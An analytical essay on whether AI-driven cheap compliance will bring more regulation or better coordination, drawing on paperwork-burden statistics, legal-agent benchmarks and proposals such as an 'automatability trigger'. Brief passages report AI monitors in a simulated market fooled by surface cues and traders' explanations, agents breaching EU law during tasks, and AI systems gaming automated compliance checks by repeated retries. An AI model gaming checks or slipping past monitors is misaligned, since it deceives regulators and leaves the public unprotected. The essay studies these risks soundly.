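# Will cheaper compliance through AI bring more rules or better coordination?

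## What compliance costs are and what AI does to them

Compliance costs are the time and money that people and firms spend to meet legal requirements, including the hours spent reading rules and filling in forms and the money spent changing what they make or do. Artificial intelligence (AI), especially language models that read and write text, has begun to take over part of this work. Some scholars expect firms and citizens to keep the savings. Others expect legislatures and agencies to notice that their rules take less time and money to obey, and to write more of them. A separate hope is that AI will help agencies and firms deal with one another better, whatever happens to the number of rules.

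Administrative cost is the part of compliance cost spent on reading rules, keeping records, filing reports and proving compliance. Substantive cost is the part spent on changing a product or behaviour. For example, a rule might require a furniture maker that uses solvent in its varnish to keep its solvent vapour emissions under a limit and report them each year. The firm incurs administrative cost when someone reads the rule, logs the solvent purchases, works out the emissions, files the form and keeps the records in case an inspector wants them. If the firm is over the limit, it also incurs the substantive cost of buying a filter or changing its varnish.

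*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) makes the same distinction. O'Keefe and Frazier, legal scholars who usually take opposite sides on regulating AI, use "automated compliance" to mean AI systems doing compliance tasks cheaply and with little human work. Firms have bought software for such tasks for years. The trade calls it RegTech, a term that covers any technology firms buy or build to meet regulatory requirements. An AI system can draft the solvent report, but the firm still has to pay for the filter.

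The two costs are sometimes hard to separate. Ordinary concrete and steel cost more when they go into a nuclear plant, because the builder must meet special requirements for quality control and quality assurance. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that this premium makes up 23 per cent of the cost of the concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of the steel. Some of the premium pays for proof of compliance, but it appears in the builder's accounts as a cost of materials.

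The solvent rule is one of many in the rule stock, which is all the rules in force at a given time, as distinct from the rules added in a year. Nobody has a clean way to count them. One method is to count words such as "shall" and "must". *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) cites a Mercatus Center figure of about 1.1 million such restrictions in US federal regulations, which contain more than 100 million words. The paperwork burden is the total time people and firms spend giving information to government.

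Suppose the state environmental office, the fire department and the federal agency all require the furniture maker's solvent figures, each on its own form and with its own definition of a solvent. The firm then has a coordination problem as well as paperwork. Coordination means people or institutions fitting their actions together so that each can rely on what the others do. One way to achieve it is harmonization, which means making different authorities' requirements consistent so that one action satisfies several of them. An AI system that fills in all three forms in a minute saves the firm time but leaves the requirements as inconsistent as before.

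Paperwork can also be useful because a long form puts off people with little at stake. An office can rely on this screening by effort to keep its queue short, but the form also puts off people with a lot at stake. *Administrative Burden* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an estimate that eligible Americans leave more than $140 billion of federal benefits unclaimed each year.

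### How large the costs are

US agencies have to estimate how much time the public spends on each of their forms per year. They multiply the number of respondents by the number of responses each submits a year and by the average time per response. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, publishes the total of these estimates and updates it daily.

On 12 September 2024 the federal paperwork burden stood at 12.1 billion hours. *Biden's Paperwork Burden Report Shows Need for Structural Reform*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, called this the highest total in the Forum's twelve years of tracking. The Forum calculated that the hours equal the work of 5.9 million full-time employees, worth $426.5 billion. *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code* (Brady, 2026), a study for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, put the latest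 total, for April 2026, at 11.4 billion hours, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) responsible for 61 per cent. The Office of Management and Budget's *Information Collection Budget* (2023) reported that the public also spent 11.4 billion hours in fiscal 2018.

Tax forms account for more than all of the 700-million-hour drop in nineteen months. The IRS share fell from about 7.9 billion hours to 6.93 billion, while the total for all other agencies rose from 4.2 billion to roughly 4.5 billion. Much of the fall in tax hours came from new estimating methods. When the IRS switched to a newer model for estate and trust returns, their estimated burden fell from 357 million hours to 31.9 million, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Average American Spends 13 Hours and $290 to File Taxes*. The switch did not make the returns any simpler. Hours and costs can also move in opposite directions.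 Between the 2025 and 2026 tax seasons, the hours for IRS paperwork fell by about 160 million while its cost rose by $14.4 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *Tracker* (2026).

The largest single item shows how unreliable the numbers are. Brokers use Form 1099-B to report their customers' sales to the IRS. The agency expects 4.36 billion of these forms a year and estimates that they take 2.18 billion hours, which is half an hour a form and nearly a fifth of the hours for all federal paperwork. Half an hour is hard to believe, because brokers produce these forms in bulk by computer. Brady notes that the IRS is still working out how to measure the burden of this type of form. Other errors have made estimates too high or too low. A GAO audit found one estimate that was more than 12 million hours too high, along with arithmetic mistakes that the agencies' own reviews had missed.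 In 2024 the US weather and oceans agency realized that it had never sought approval for a set of citizen-science projects, and 202 million hours of existing paperwork were added to the federal total at once.

So the official total gives little more than the order of magnitude. If software halved the time people actually spend on a form, the total would not change until the agency revised its estimate.

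Payroll data provide a better measure for firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) scored how closely each of 19,636 tasks in a government database of occupations relates to regulation. They then combined the scores with data on which occupations each workplace employs and what it pays them. They found that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on regulatory tasks. On a payroll of $10 million that is $134,000, perhaps one or two salaries. A looser definition of a regulatory task raises the share to 3.3 per cent, according to *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, an NBER digest of the paper, so estimates of the national cost for 2014 range from $78.7 billion to $239 billion.

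In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang report that firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of their wages on compliance, about 47 per cent more than the share at the smallest firms and 18 per cent more than at the largest. This may be because small firms escape many rules and large firms spread a fixed cost over more staff. If so, cheap automation should help mid-sized firms most, since they face the full set of rules but have fewer staff over whom to spread the cost.

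The measure leaves out work that firms send to outside lawyers and accountants. This omission seems small, since outside advisers account for 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, according to industry surveys cited in the Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a brief on the same research. A wider count, based on government forms instead of payrolls, gives a higher figure. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* reports an estimate by Joseph Kalmenovitz, an economist at the University of Rochester, that federal paperwork took up 3.2 per cent of total working hours in an average year between 1980 and 2020. His estimate relies on the agencies' own estimates, so it has the same weaknesses.

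Companies attribute 93 per cent of their compliance costs to labour, according to a survey cited in The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. This figure matters most for AI because labour is what AI might replace. But labour also includes physical work, and a language model does not reduce the time an engineer spends walking the factory floor to check valves.

### What AI does now and what still needs people

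The best measurements of AI's effect come from legal work, which is similar enough to compliance work to be useful. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, cites one experiment in which people with AI finished legal tasks 12 to 32 per cent sooner, and a later one in which law students' productivity rose by as much as 130 per cent. In a 2026 survey across 27 countries, 40 per cent of attorneys worked in offices that use AI, up from 22 per cent a year before.

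In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a test of whether AI can replace a professional's hours of work rather than only help with them. Its Legal Agent Benchmark gives an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) a realistic assignment and grades the result against a list of criteria. The agent gets credit only if it meets every criterion (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best of 28 models, Claude Fable 5, completed 14.2 per cent of the tasks in full, at about $19 a task. Thirteen models completed none. By the autumn the best result in a separate run by Vals AI was 27.1 per cent, from Gemini 4 Argon. The two runs differ in set-up, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but progress over a few months was clearly fast.

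The same Gemini model met 96.3 per cent of the individual criteria. The gap between 96 and 27 per cent arises mostly because small chances of error compound. If a filing has 35 entries and each independently has a 96.3 per cent chance of being right, the whole filing is correct about 27 per cent of the time. That is tolerable under a rule that lets the filer correct a wrong line after the agency sends the return back. But if one wrong line means a fine, someone has to check all 35, which takes back some of the time that AI saved.

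The errors also cluster in particular kinds of work. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* reports that agents speed up research, drafting and document review, but cannot yet be left to reach a final legal conclusion that depends on several sources. They often read each source correctly but fail to combine them. For the furniture maker, AI can find the rule, collect the purchase records and draft the report. But when an exemption in one statute refers to a definition in another, a person still has to decide whether a new varnish qualifies, or at least make the final check.

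Monitoring is also a weak spot. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market with AI traders bound by rules and AI monitors looking for manipulation. The traders submitted orders that broke the rules, and the monitors relied on surface clues. When the experimenters removed actor names that revealed each party's role, the monitors' score on a standard accuracy measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A conventional detector trained on labelled examples did better with the same evidence. Claude Fable wrongly accepted more orders when they came with the traders' reasons, which matters for compliance files because they consist largely of explanations. Telling it to explicitly check each order reduced the error.

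An agent given a job other than compliance may also break the law while doing it. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests in which agents complied with EU law 31 per cent of the time on average. Giving them the statute's text and worked examples of the breaches to avoid raised the average to 44 per cent, and the best model reached 70 per cent. A firm that hands its operations to agents may therefore add to its compliance work even as it automates the forms.

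Some human work will remain however good the models become, because the law requires it. Dave and colleagues point out that US federal agencies, for instance, must keep human oversight over AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant legal or safety effects. The share of compliance work that only people can do therefore depends partly on technology and partly on the choices of whoever writes the rules. O'Keefe and Frazier expect some compliance costs to remain hard to automate for a good while, and propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that puts a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain* (Hodge, 2026) reports that firms are investing more in AI for compliance despite doubts about whether its output is right.

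### The rebound effect

When an activity becomes cheaper, people may do more of it, and part of the expected saving disappears. Economists call the lost share the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is what would follow if nothing else changed. With a rebound of zero, the whole saving is realised. At 100 per cent, none of it is. Above 100 per cent, total use rises, which is called backfire. It is also known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

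Suppose a firm spends 100 hours a year complying with a rule. AI could in principle do 80 hours of that work, and the other 20 need a person. If AI removes 90 per cent of the 80, the expected saving is 72 hours, and the firm still spends 28. If the legislature then doubles the number of such rules because they take less time to follow, the firm spends 56 hours, and its actual saving is 44. The rebound, or the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 1 − 44/72, about 39 per cent.

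| Rules of this kind | Total hours | Hours only people can do | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before AI | 100 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 0% |
| 2 | 56 | 40 | 39% |
| 3 | 84 | 60 | 78% |
| about 3.6 | 100 | 71 | 100% |
| 5 | 140 | 100 | 156% |

Total hours return to their old level only when the number of rules grows to about 3.6 times what it was (100 divided by 28), which is a fair reason for optimism. With twice the rules, the firm still spends 44 fewer hours than before, but the third column shows that the work only people can do rises from 20 hours to 40. Those hours fall on the compliance officer or the engineer who signs the report. Such people are scarce, so a firm could save hours overall and still not have enough of their time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took an average of 148 days to fill a post in fiscal 2023, according to figures in Dave and colleagues.

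The result is sensitive to the inputs. If someone has to spend 10 hours checking the AI's work, each rule takes 38 hours, and total hours return to their old level once there are 2.6 times as many rules. If the AI eliminates all 80 hours of the work it can do, each rule still takes 20 hours, and the threshold rises only to five times as many rules. Past a certain point, reducing the human judgement a rule requires helps more than improving the software.

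A rebound is hard to measure because it includes only the rules that exist *because* compliance became cheaper. In 2025 Congress created savings accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts, and the form for opening one added 64.9 million hours to the federal paperwork total. Nothing suggests that AI had any part in that decision. A rising rule count is therefore weak evidence of a rebound unless one also knows how many rules would have been made anyway. A rebound can also leave the public better off, if the extra rules prevent more harm than they cost.

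### Three outcomes that can part company

AI could affect how many rules there are, how much work they cause, and how well people and institutions coordinate. In the worked example, the number of rules doubled while the hours of work fell by 44 per cent. Paperwork can also grow while most new rules are deregulatory. Up to August 2026, US agencies had labelled 70 of the year's rules deregulatory and 13 regulatory, and the year's net regulatory savings came to about $1 trillion, according to the American Action Forum's *Another Up-and-Down Week* (2026). Over the same months, annual paperwork rose by 107.2 million hours, so the savings must have come from substantive costs. A regulatory budget, which caps the number or cost of rules so that adding one requires removing another, could therefore meet its cap and still leave people with more paperwork.

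Cheaper compliance doesn't necessarily improve coordination, because much of the delay in regulation arises between organizations. Dave and colleagues, most of them engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, modelled the review of a new reactor design, which in their baseline costs $89 million and takes 42 months. If the applicant and the regulator each use AI agents separately, the cost falls to between $54 million and $74 million and the time to 21 months. If the agents also share a protocol, a common format for questions, answers and records, the cost falls to between $21 million and $44 million and the time to 15 months. These projections are calibrated on 1,236 licensing documents and a working pilot, but they come from people who are proposing the protocol, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion. The reasoning is still sound, because faster drafting on both sides does little to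 shorten the months that each organization spends working out what the other meant.

Such a protocol would probably need a rule to make everyone use it. The furniture maker's three agencies would probably need one too before they accepted a single solvent report with one definition. That regulation would add to the number of rules while reducing the firm's work. But if AI fills in the three forms cheaply enough, the firm may never ask for the regulation.

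## The case that compliance will cost almost nothing

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes the most confident forecast of cheap compliance. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that most rules should count as imposing no compliance burden. He assumes only the models of 2025 and modest improvements on them, not AI that matches people at everything.

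Ohm uses "compliance burden" to mean administrative cost, including the cost of the harder steps that have needed human judgement until now. The term excludes substantive cost, such as the expense to police of dismantling their facial recognition system and finding other ways to investigate when a city bans the technology.

The argument starts from the claim that most compliance work is legal work, such as reading rules, keeping up with changes, assessing risks and writing reports. This work is at the simpler end of legal work, closer to reviewing a routine contract than to advising on strategy. AI already speeds up legal work in controlled experiments, so it should do at least as well at compliance. Once it does, opponents of a new rule can no longer object to the cost of compliance and have to argue that the rule itself is bad. Ohm expects many proposals to fail on those grounds.

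The case depends heavily on the claim that compliance is simpler than other legal work, but the evidence for that claim is thin. Ohm points to American law schools' degrees in compliance, which take one year instead of three and are often taught online. That suggests people can learn the work quickly, but it may still be hard for software, for instance when it means finding out from three departments what happened last month. AI agents' low scores on complete legal assignments don't settle whether AI can handle ordinary compliance either, because those assignments may be harder.

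Ohm answers readers who think the models make too many mistakes by arguing that if AI is too unreliable even for rote compliance, governments surely need to regulate it. This may justify regulating AI, but it doesn't support the forecast that compliance will cost almost nothing. If the models keep making mistakes, firms will keep paying people to do the work, and complying with a tax rule or a solvent rule will cost about what it does now.

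### The AI Act and a photograph in Hamburg

Ohm supports the general argument about legal work with two examples. One is the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which critics have called crippling. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost. For some types of system, estimates of the compliance cost run as high as €400,000.

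Ohm goes through the Act's duties and concludes that AI can do each at least in part. The Act is as long as a novel, and a model can summarize it in seconds. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must document the system's purpose and design, assess the training data for bias and write instructions for customers. Language models can draft all of this. They can also help make training material for staff and write some of the security code, although Ohm accepts that cybersecurity still needs human experts.

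Drafting is only part of the job. A model can describe how a developer collected its training data only if someone kept a record. Marino and Lane, researchers at the University of Cambridge, are at least as convinced as Ohm that compliance will become automatic. They think manual checks cannot keep up with AI systems that change all the time. Yet they warn that gathering the necessary information is a large task. The information has to be complete and current, and some of it comes from outside suppliers whom the developer has little reason to trust. Verifying suppliers' claims without direct access to their data is still an open research problem. The furniture maker has the same difficulty. If its varnish supplier misstates the solvent content, the AI will copy the wrong figure into the form.

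Ohm's other example is a German copyright case. LAION, a non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. It downloaded the pictures, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke, to check that the descriptions matched. German law permits such copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. Rights holders can opt out, but for online works they must do so in "machine-readable" form. Kneschke's picture agency had written its opt-out in ordinary prose on its website, according to the court press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

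In September 2024 a Hamburg court reasoned that prose could count as machine-readable because AI can now understand it. Ohm treats this as a court recognizing that AI can automatically find and obey the wishes of countless website owners, a compliance task that was once infeasible.

The court's position was weaker than Ohm's account suggests. It took no final stance on the point, as *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* explains, and LAION won under a separate exception for scientific research. In December 2025 an appeal court also found for LAION. It rejected the prose opt-out because software in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, could not automatically identify and process such a text, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* notes that the appeal court based its ruling on the technology of the time,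 so a court might well decide differently about a download in 2025.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported from the hearing that the court may have to put questions to the EU's highest court before it can rule. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for the German court's decision.

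If the courts eventually accept prose opt-outs, that would support Ohm's view of what AI can do, but everyone who collects data from the web would then have to read the terms of every site. That duty makes sense only because AI has made the reading cheap. At a hundredth of a cent per image, checking 5.85 billion images would cost $585,000. A sensible collector would read each site's terms once and pay far less, but a tiny cost multiplied by billions can still matter to a non-profit.

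### The costs that automation leaves

O'Keefe and Frazier agree with Ohm that compliance costs will fall, but they expect more of them to remain. Ohm acknowledges that firms will have to pay to set up and run AI agents, and that some rules require people to deal with one another, for example through board scrutiny or public consultation. He adds that compliance with ambiguous rules will be hard to automate. He still concludes that the burden will soon be "nothing but a bad memory of days past".

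O'Keefe and Frazier add physical work, such as guarding a data centre, and red-teaming by humans, in which people try to make an AI model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. Waiting periods are another example. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), AI cannot shorten the wait.

Some of these costs will shrink more than others. AI can prepare the papers for a board meeting, but the members still have to read them and meet. O'Keefe suggested in a discussion of the paper on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that a developer using AI might do six months of checking in three (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). The firm would gain nothing, though, until the legislature shortened the required period. The cost of dealing with ambiguity looks hardest to reduce, because a model can propose a reading of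 an unclear clause but cannot make the regulator agree. Ohm mentions that critics find parts of the AI Act vague or contradictory, so his main example includes some of the work he expects to be hard to automate.

Neither forecast includes an estimate of how much human work would remain, which determines how many new rules it would take to bring a firm back to its old workload. If AI leaves 20 hours of human work in a 100-hour rule, five such rules are enough, but if it leaves only 2 hours, it takes fifty.

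A rule also imposes costs through what it forbids or requires. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store. Cheaper paperwork might have saved some of them, but not those that made their money from something the law restricts. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who hosted the podcast, made a similar point about large technology companies, which object to the substance of a rule because the cost of the paperwork is negligible for them. O'Keefe welcomed this, saying that if AI takes care of the paperwork, people can argue about whether the rule is worth having.

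### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Even if Ohm is right that compliance costs will fall, a legislature still has to decide what to do before they have fallen. O'Keefe and Frazier call this a sequencing problem. Expecting costs to fall is sometimes reasonable. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan aimed to limit carbon emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before power stations had to comply, but later estimates of the cost of compliance were well below the first ones, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. But a start-up that must comply this year has to pay this year's costs, even if it expects them to be lower in three years.

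Their automatability trigger is meant to avoid this problem. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier describe it as a trade in which people who want AI regulation agree to wait, and people who oppose it commit now to accepting it later. A fixed starting date could serve the same purpose, but nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so the date could easily be too early or too late.

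Their model text belongs to an imaginary law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain AI models without permission. The law covers a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing and if it gives serious help to a would-be maker of pathogens. Serious help means that someone without advanced training in synthetic biology becomes 50 per cent more likely to succeed, or can do it at half the cost. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists which

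- can tell whether the law covers a given model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each;
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms, at no more than $10,000 per model;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

Human experts do most of this testing today. As an illustration, O'Keefe made up a present cost of perhaps $1 million per evaluation.

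The 1 per cent limits are harder to meet than they look. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it catch about 300 known dangerous models without a miss. That many probably don't exist, and building them for the test would be a bad idea. False alarms are also a problem. If 5 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a tool with both error rates at 1 per cent will flag about 15 models, 10 of them harmless. The developers of those 10 would probably want human experts to clear them, and the $10,000 cap doesn't cover the experts.

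The text leaves the determination to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", which would allow weaker evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier also concede that nothing in their draft forces a decision, so an administration hostile to regulation could delay one for a long time. Firms might also challenge the determination in court.

Rozenshtein offered car emissions as a counterexample, where regulators have often set a standard and a date before the technology existed and left manufacturers to work out how to meet it. In reply, Frazier suggested combining the two approaches, so that the law takes effect after, say, three years even if no cheap tool has appeared. A reluctant Secretary could then not delay the law indefinitely, but low costs would no longer be guaranteed, because firms would have to comply at full price if the tool came late.

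A trigger could also come too late to protect the public. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. But some dangers don't grow that way. Frazier himself mentions companion chatbots, which can influence young users and need comparatively little computing power. Waiting for an automated compliance tool would leave people exposed to harms like these.

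AI companies could avoid the law for as long as nobody built the tool, so it matters who would build it. O'Keefe expects an outside firm to build it on top of an existing model, and points out that antitrust law would probably stop the big developers from agreeing to hold it back. Frazier thinks governments would pay for it. Both answers are plausible if the law covers enough companies to give the tool many customers, but less so if it covers only a handful.

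No legislature appears to have adopted an automatability trigger or considered a bill containing one. In early 2026 O'Keefe said that members of Congress should not yet copy the model text into a bill. Legislatures do use similar devices called sunrise clauses, which delay a law until some condition holds. Some US states, for example, allow no new occupational licence until a study finds a need for it.

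### What small firms would gain

Frazier said that updating a privacy policy can cost a start-up about $5,000 in outside legal fees, and that a start-up's running costs are typically around $55,000 a month. The update therefore takes about 9 per cent of a month's spending. A company with its own legal department would hardly notice the expense. Ohm expects cheap consultancies that use AI to bring the same service to small businesses.

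AI laws often exempt small developers to protect them, commonly through a compute threshold, which applies the law only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. As O'Keefe and Frazier point out, a threshold makes sure that the firms paying for compliance are rich, but it does little to limit what they pay. A trigger with a price cap would limit the cost for everyone. A $10,000 evaluation would add 0.1 per cent to a $10 million computing bill. The benefit depends on competition among the sellers of compliance tools, because a dominant seller could keep much of the saving for itself.

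Small firms might also lose their exemptions. Frazier said there is little reason not to regulate everyone if compliance costs almost nothing. Newly regulated firms would then face whatever human work and substantive costs AI cannot remove. Ohm worries that cheap compliance could also tempt governments to write needlessly complex law.

### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

Rozenshtein raised an objection with O'Keefe and Frazier based on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it. If software decides whether a firm complies, firms may train their systems to satisfy the software while the harm the legislature was worried about continues.

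Frazier replied that firms need a reward to game a system, and that under automated compliance a firm has little reason to change its behaviour for the sake of a score, because it carries on as before while AI does the reporting in the background. But O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest in the paper that firms which properly use an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections, or enjoy a presumption in court that they obeyed the law. Both would be valuable rewards, which is hard to reconcile with Frazier's reply. The paper says that firms which mislead or manipulate the system should lose the protection, but a regulator would first have to catch them.

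O'Keefe also conceded that he expects AI to optimize against measures more aggressively than people do. He thinks legislatures and regulators will still be responsible for choosing good measures. AI could help them by looking for loopholes in a draft rule before it takes effect.

The problem can arise even when nobody intends to cheat. Marino and Lane propose a compliance system with two parts. An "Inspector" checks whether an AI system obeys the law, and a "Mechanic" alters the system and sends it back for another check until it passes. Suppose the Inspector passes 1 per cent of systems that break the law, and the Mechanic tries 50 repairs that don't work. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those repairs passes is about 40 per cent. Marino and Lane regard passing an unlawful system as worse than failing a lawful one and ask for an Inspector that rarely does so,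 but the more attempts the Mechanic gets, the rarer the error has to be. A regulator could guard against this with a second check, provided that someone pays for it and keeps it secret from the Mechanic.

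## The case that cheap compliance will bring more rules

A forecast of what each rule will cost to obey leaves open how many rules there will be. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that the number may grow precisely because the cost falls. Chang, a research fellow at New York University's law school, writes mainly about lawyers' jobs and expects AI to create more legal work than it removes. Regulation takes up about a page and a half of the essay. The argument there has four steps:

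- The cost of compliance restrains rule-makers, who have to weigh their goals against the burden they impose.
- AI lowers that cost.
- Legislatures and agencies still want more rules than they have.
- So they make more, and the new rules bring back the work that AI removed.

Chang words the conclusion cautiously and says only that new regulation "may" follow.

### How well the steps hold up

The best-supported step in this argument is that AI lowers the cost of compliance. Chang relies on O'Keefe and Frazier for this claim. For legal work in general, Chang cites a test in which AI tools finished tasks such as summarizing documents six to eighty times faster than lawyers.

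The claim that cost restrains rule-makers is mostly assertion. Chang cites two works for it, one by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan on how policy design divides burdens between the state and citizens, and one by Cass Sunstein on the trade-off between guarding a programme against abuse and keeping it easy to use. Nothing Chang reports from either work shows that officials make fewer rules when compliance is expensive.

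Chang offers theories for the unmet demand. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their agencies' budgets, which gives them little reason to simplify anything. Political scientists have described "layering", in which legislatures add new requirements without replacing old ones. These are reasonable explanations of why the number of rules grows, but under them it would grow even if compliance never became cheaper.

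One of the theories works against the argument. Chang notes that firms that have already paid to comply often resist deregulation, because the rules keep out competitors that haven't. If AI makes compliance cheap for newcomers too, the rules protect established firms less, so those firms have less reason to defend them. Only rules with a high substantive cost would still keep rivals out.

The last step requires a rebound of 100 per cent, enough to bring back all the work that AI removed. In the earlier worked example, that took about 3.6 times as many rules. In the energy research that Chang cites, the rebound is smaller. Consumers' and firms' direct responses to better efficiency typically cancel 20 to 40 per cent of the expected saving, and price effects in oil markets cancel another 20 to 30 per cent. Together, these give a total rebound of 40 to 70 per cent. In the worked example, that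 would correspond to 2 to 2.8 times as many rules, and the firm would still save 22 to 43 of its 100 hours.

Chang's other examples are mixed. New urban motorways in the United States fill up almost completely with extra traffic, but the case of bank tellers is less clear. After cash machines spread, the number of tellers per urban branch fell from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. If both figures cover the same years, urban branches had about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total, a rebound of 80 per cent. Chang says that the total number of tellers grew, but the supporting figure covers 1999 to 2009.

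It is also doubtful that the number of rules responds to price as fuel use does. A driver pays for his own petrol and stops when another trip isn't worth the money, whereas a legislature makes rules that firms pay to follow. Cheaper compliance therefore affects the legislature only if it was already listening to firms' complaints. In that case, it may now hear fewer of them and add rules past the point where a driver would stop. Otherwise, cheaper compliance changes little.

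### Law that only machines can follow

Chang quotes Ohm in support, although Ohm has a slightly different worry, which is that legislatures may write laws "beyond human comprehension" if machines handle compliance. At present a rule has to be simple enough for a compliance officer to follow, but that limit disappears once software can follow a rule of any length.

For example, a future solvent rule might set a different limit for each hour, depending on the wind, the temperature and what nearby factories are emitting. This could be better than a fixed limit, because it would be strict only when fumes build up. But the furniture maker could not tell from reading the rule whether the workshop may varnish a table on Tuesday afternoon. If the firm's software and the inspector's software gave different answers, the firm and the inspector would have trouble working out which was right.

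Ohm expects such law to create "warrens of arbitrage, fraud, and unfair competition", presumably because the firms with the best software would find gaps that nobody else could see. Legislatures tend to close gaps by adding more text, which can open further gaps. Ohm wants lawmakers to keep writing law on a human scale even when they no longer have to. That is good advice, but nothing in the proposal would make them follow it.

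This warning could come true even if Chang's does not. The solvent rule might take the firm no more time than before, and it would still count as one rule, so the change would not show up in either the number of rules or the paperwork burden.

### Rules also become cheaper to write

AI can draft rules as well as comply with them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) that American legislators already want more detailed laws than their staff can produce. They cite a study of federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which measured each law's complexity by how precisely it divided power among agencies and officials. Major laws passed while different parties controlled Congress and the White House were 65 per cent more complex than similar laws passed under one party. A Congress that distrusts the president writes more detailed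 laws to leave the president's agencies less discretion.

The Supreme Court added to this demand in 2024 when it overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in what statutes left open. Congress now has more reason to write the details itself. Schneier and Sanders think an AI tool could help a legislator's office about as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. It could draft text on crop-harvesting machinery and street lighting equally well, so one office could deal with more subjects at once.

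The court's decision and distrust between the parties would make laws more detailed even if AI did not make compliance cheaper. So Schneier and Sanders' reason to expect more complex law still applies even if Chang is wrong about what restrains rule-makers.

Easier drafting may make laws more detailed without making them much faster to pass. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an AI system that is supposed to speed up lawmaking, from research to enactment, by up to 70 per cent, according to the Dubai Media Office. *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, a later essay on Schneier's blog, replies that drafting is "rarely the bottleneck", because people still have to bargain over what a law should do. It predicts that AI will instead add detail, with separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. Some could be loopholes that benefit one firm and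 that no human reader notices. The Emirati government seems aware of the risk, since its white paper on the system puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.

In the US House of Representatives, AI has already moved some of the work from drafting bills to checking them. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office drafts written with Claude or ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office on the technology said that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing the bills from scratch.

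The office was already busy. In the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. It now has 59 per cent more lawyers than in the 2019–2020 Congress, but they have 22 per cent less experience on average. If AI doubled the number of drafts, these lawyers would have to check them all, and Congress would still have the same number of days to vote.

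### Agencies that draft with AI

Agencies write most of the detailed rules that firms have to follow, and they face fewer votes than Congress does. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules that were "good enough" and told staff, "We're flooding the zone," according to notes of the meeting. He said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years.

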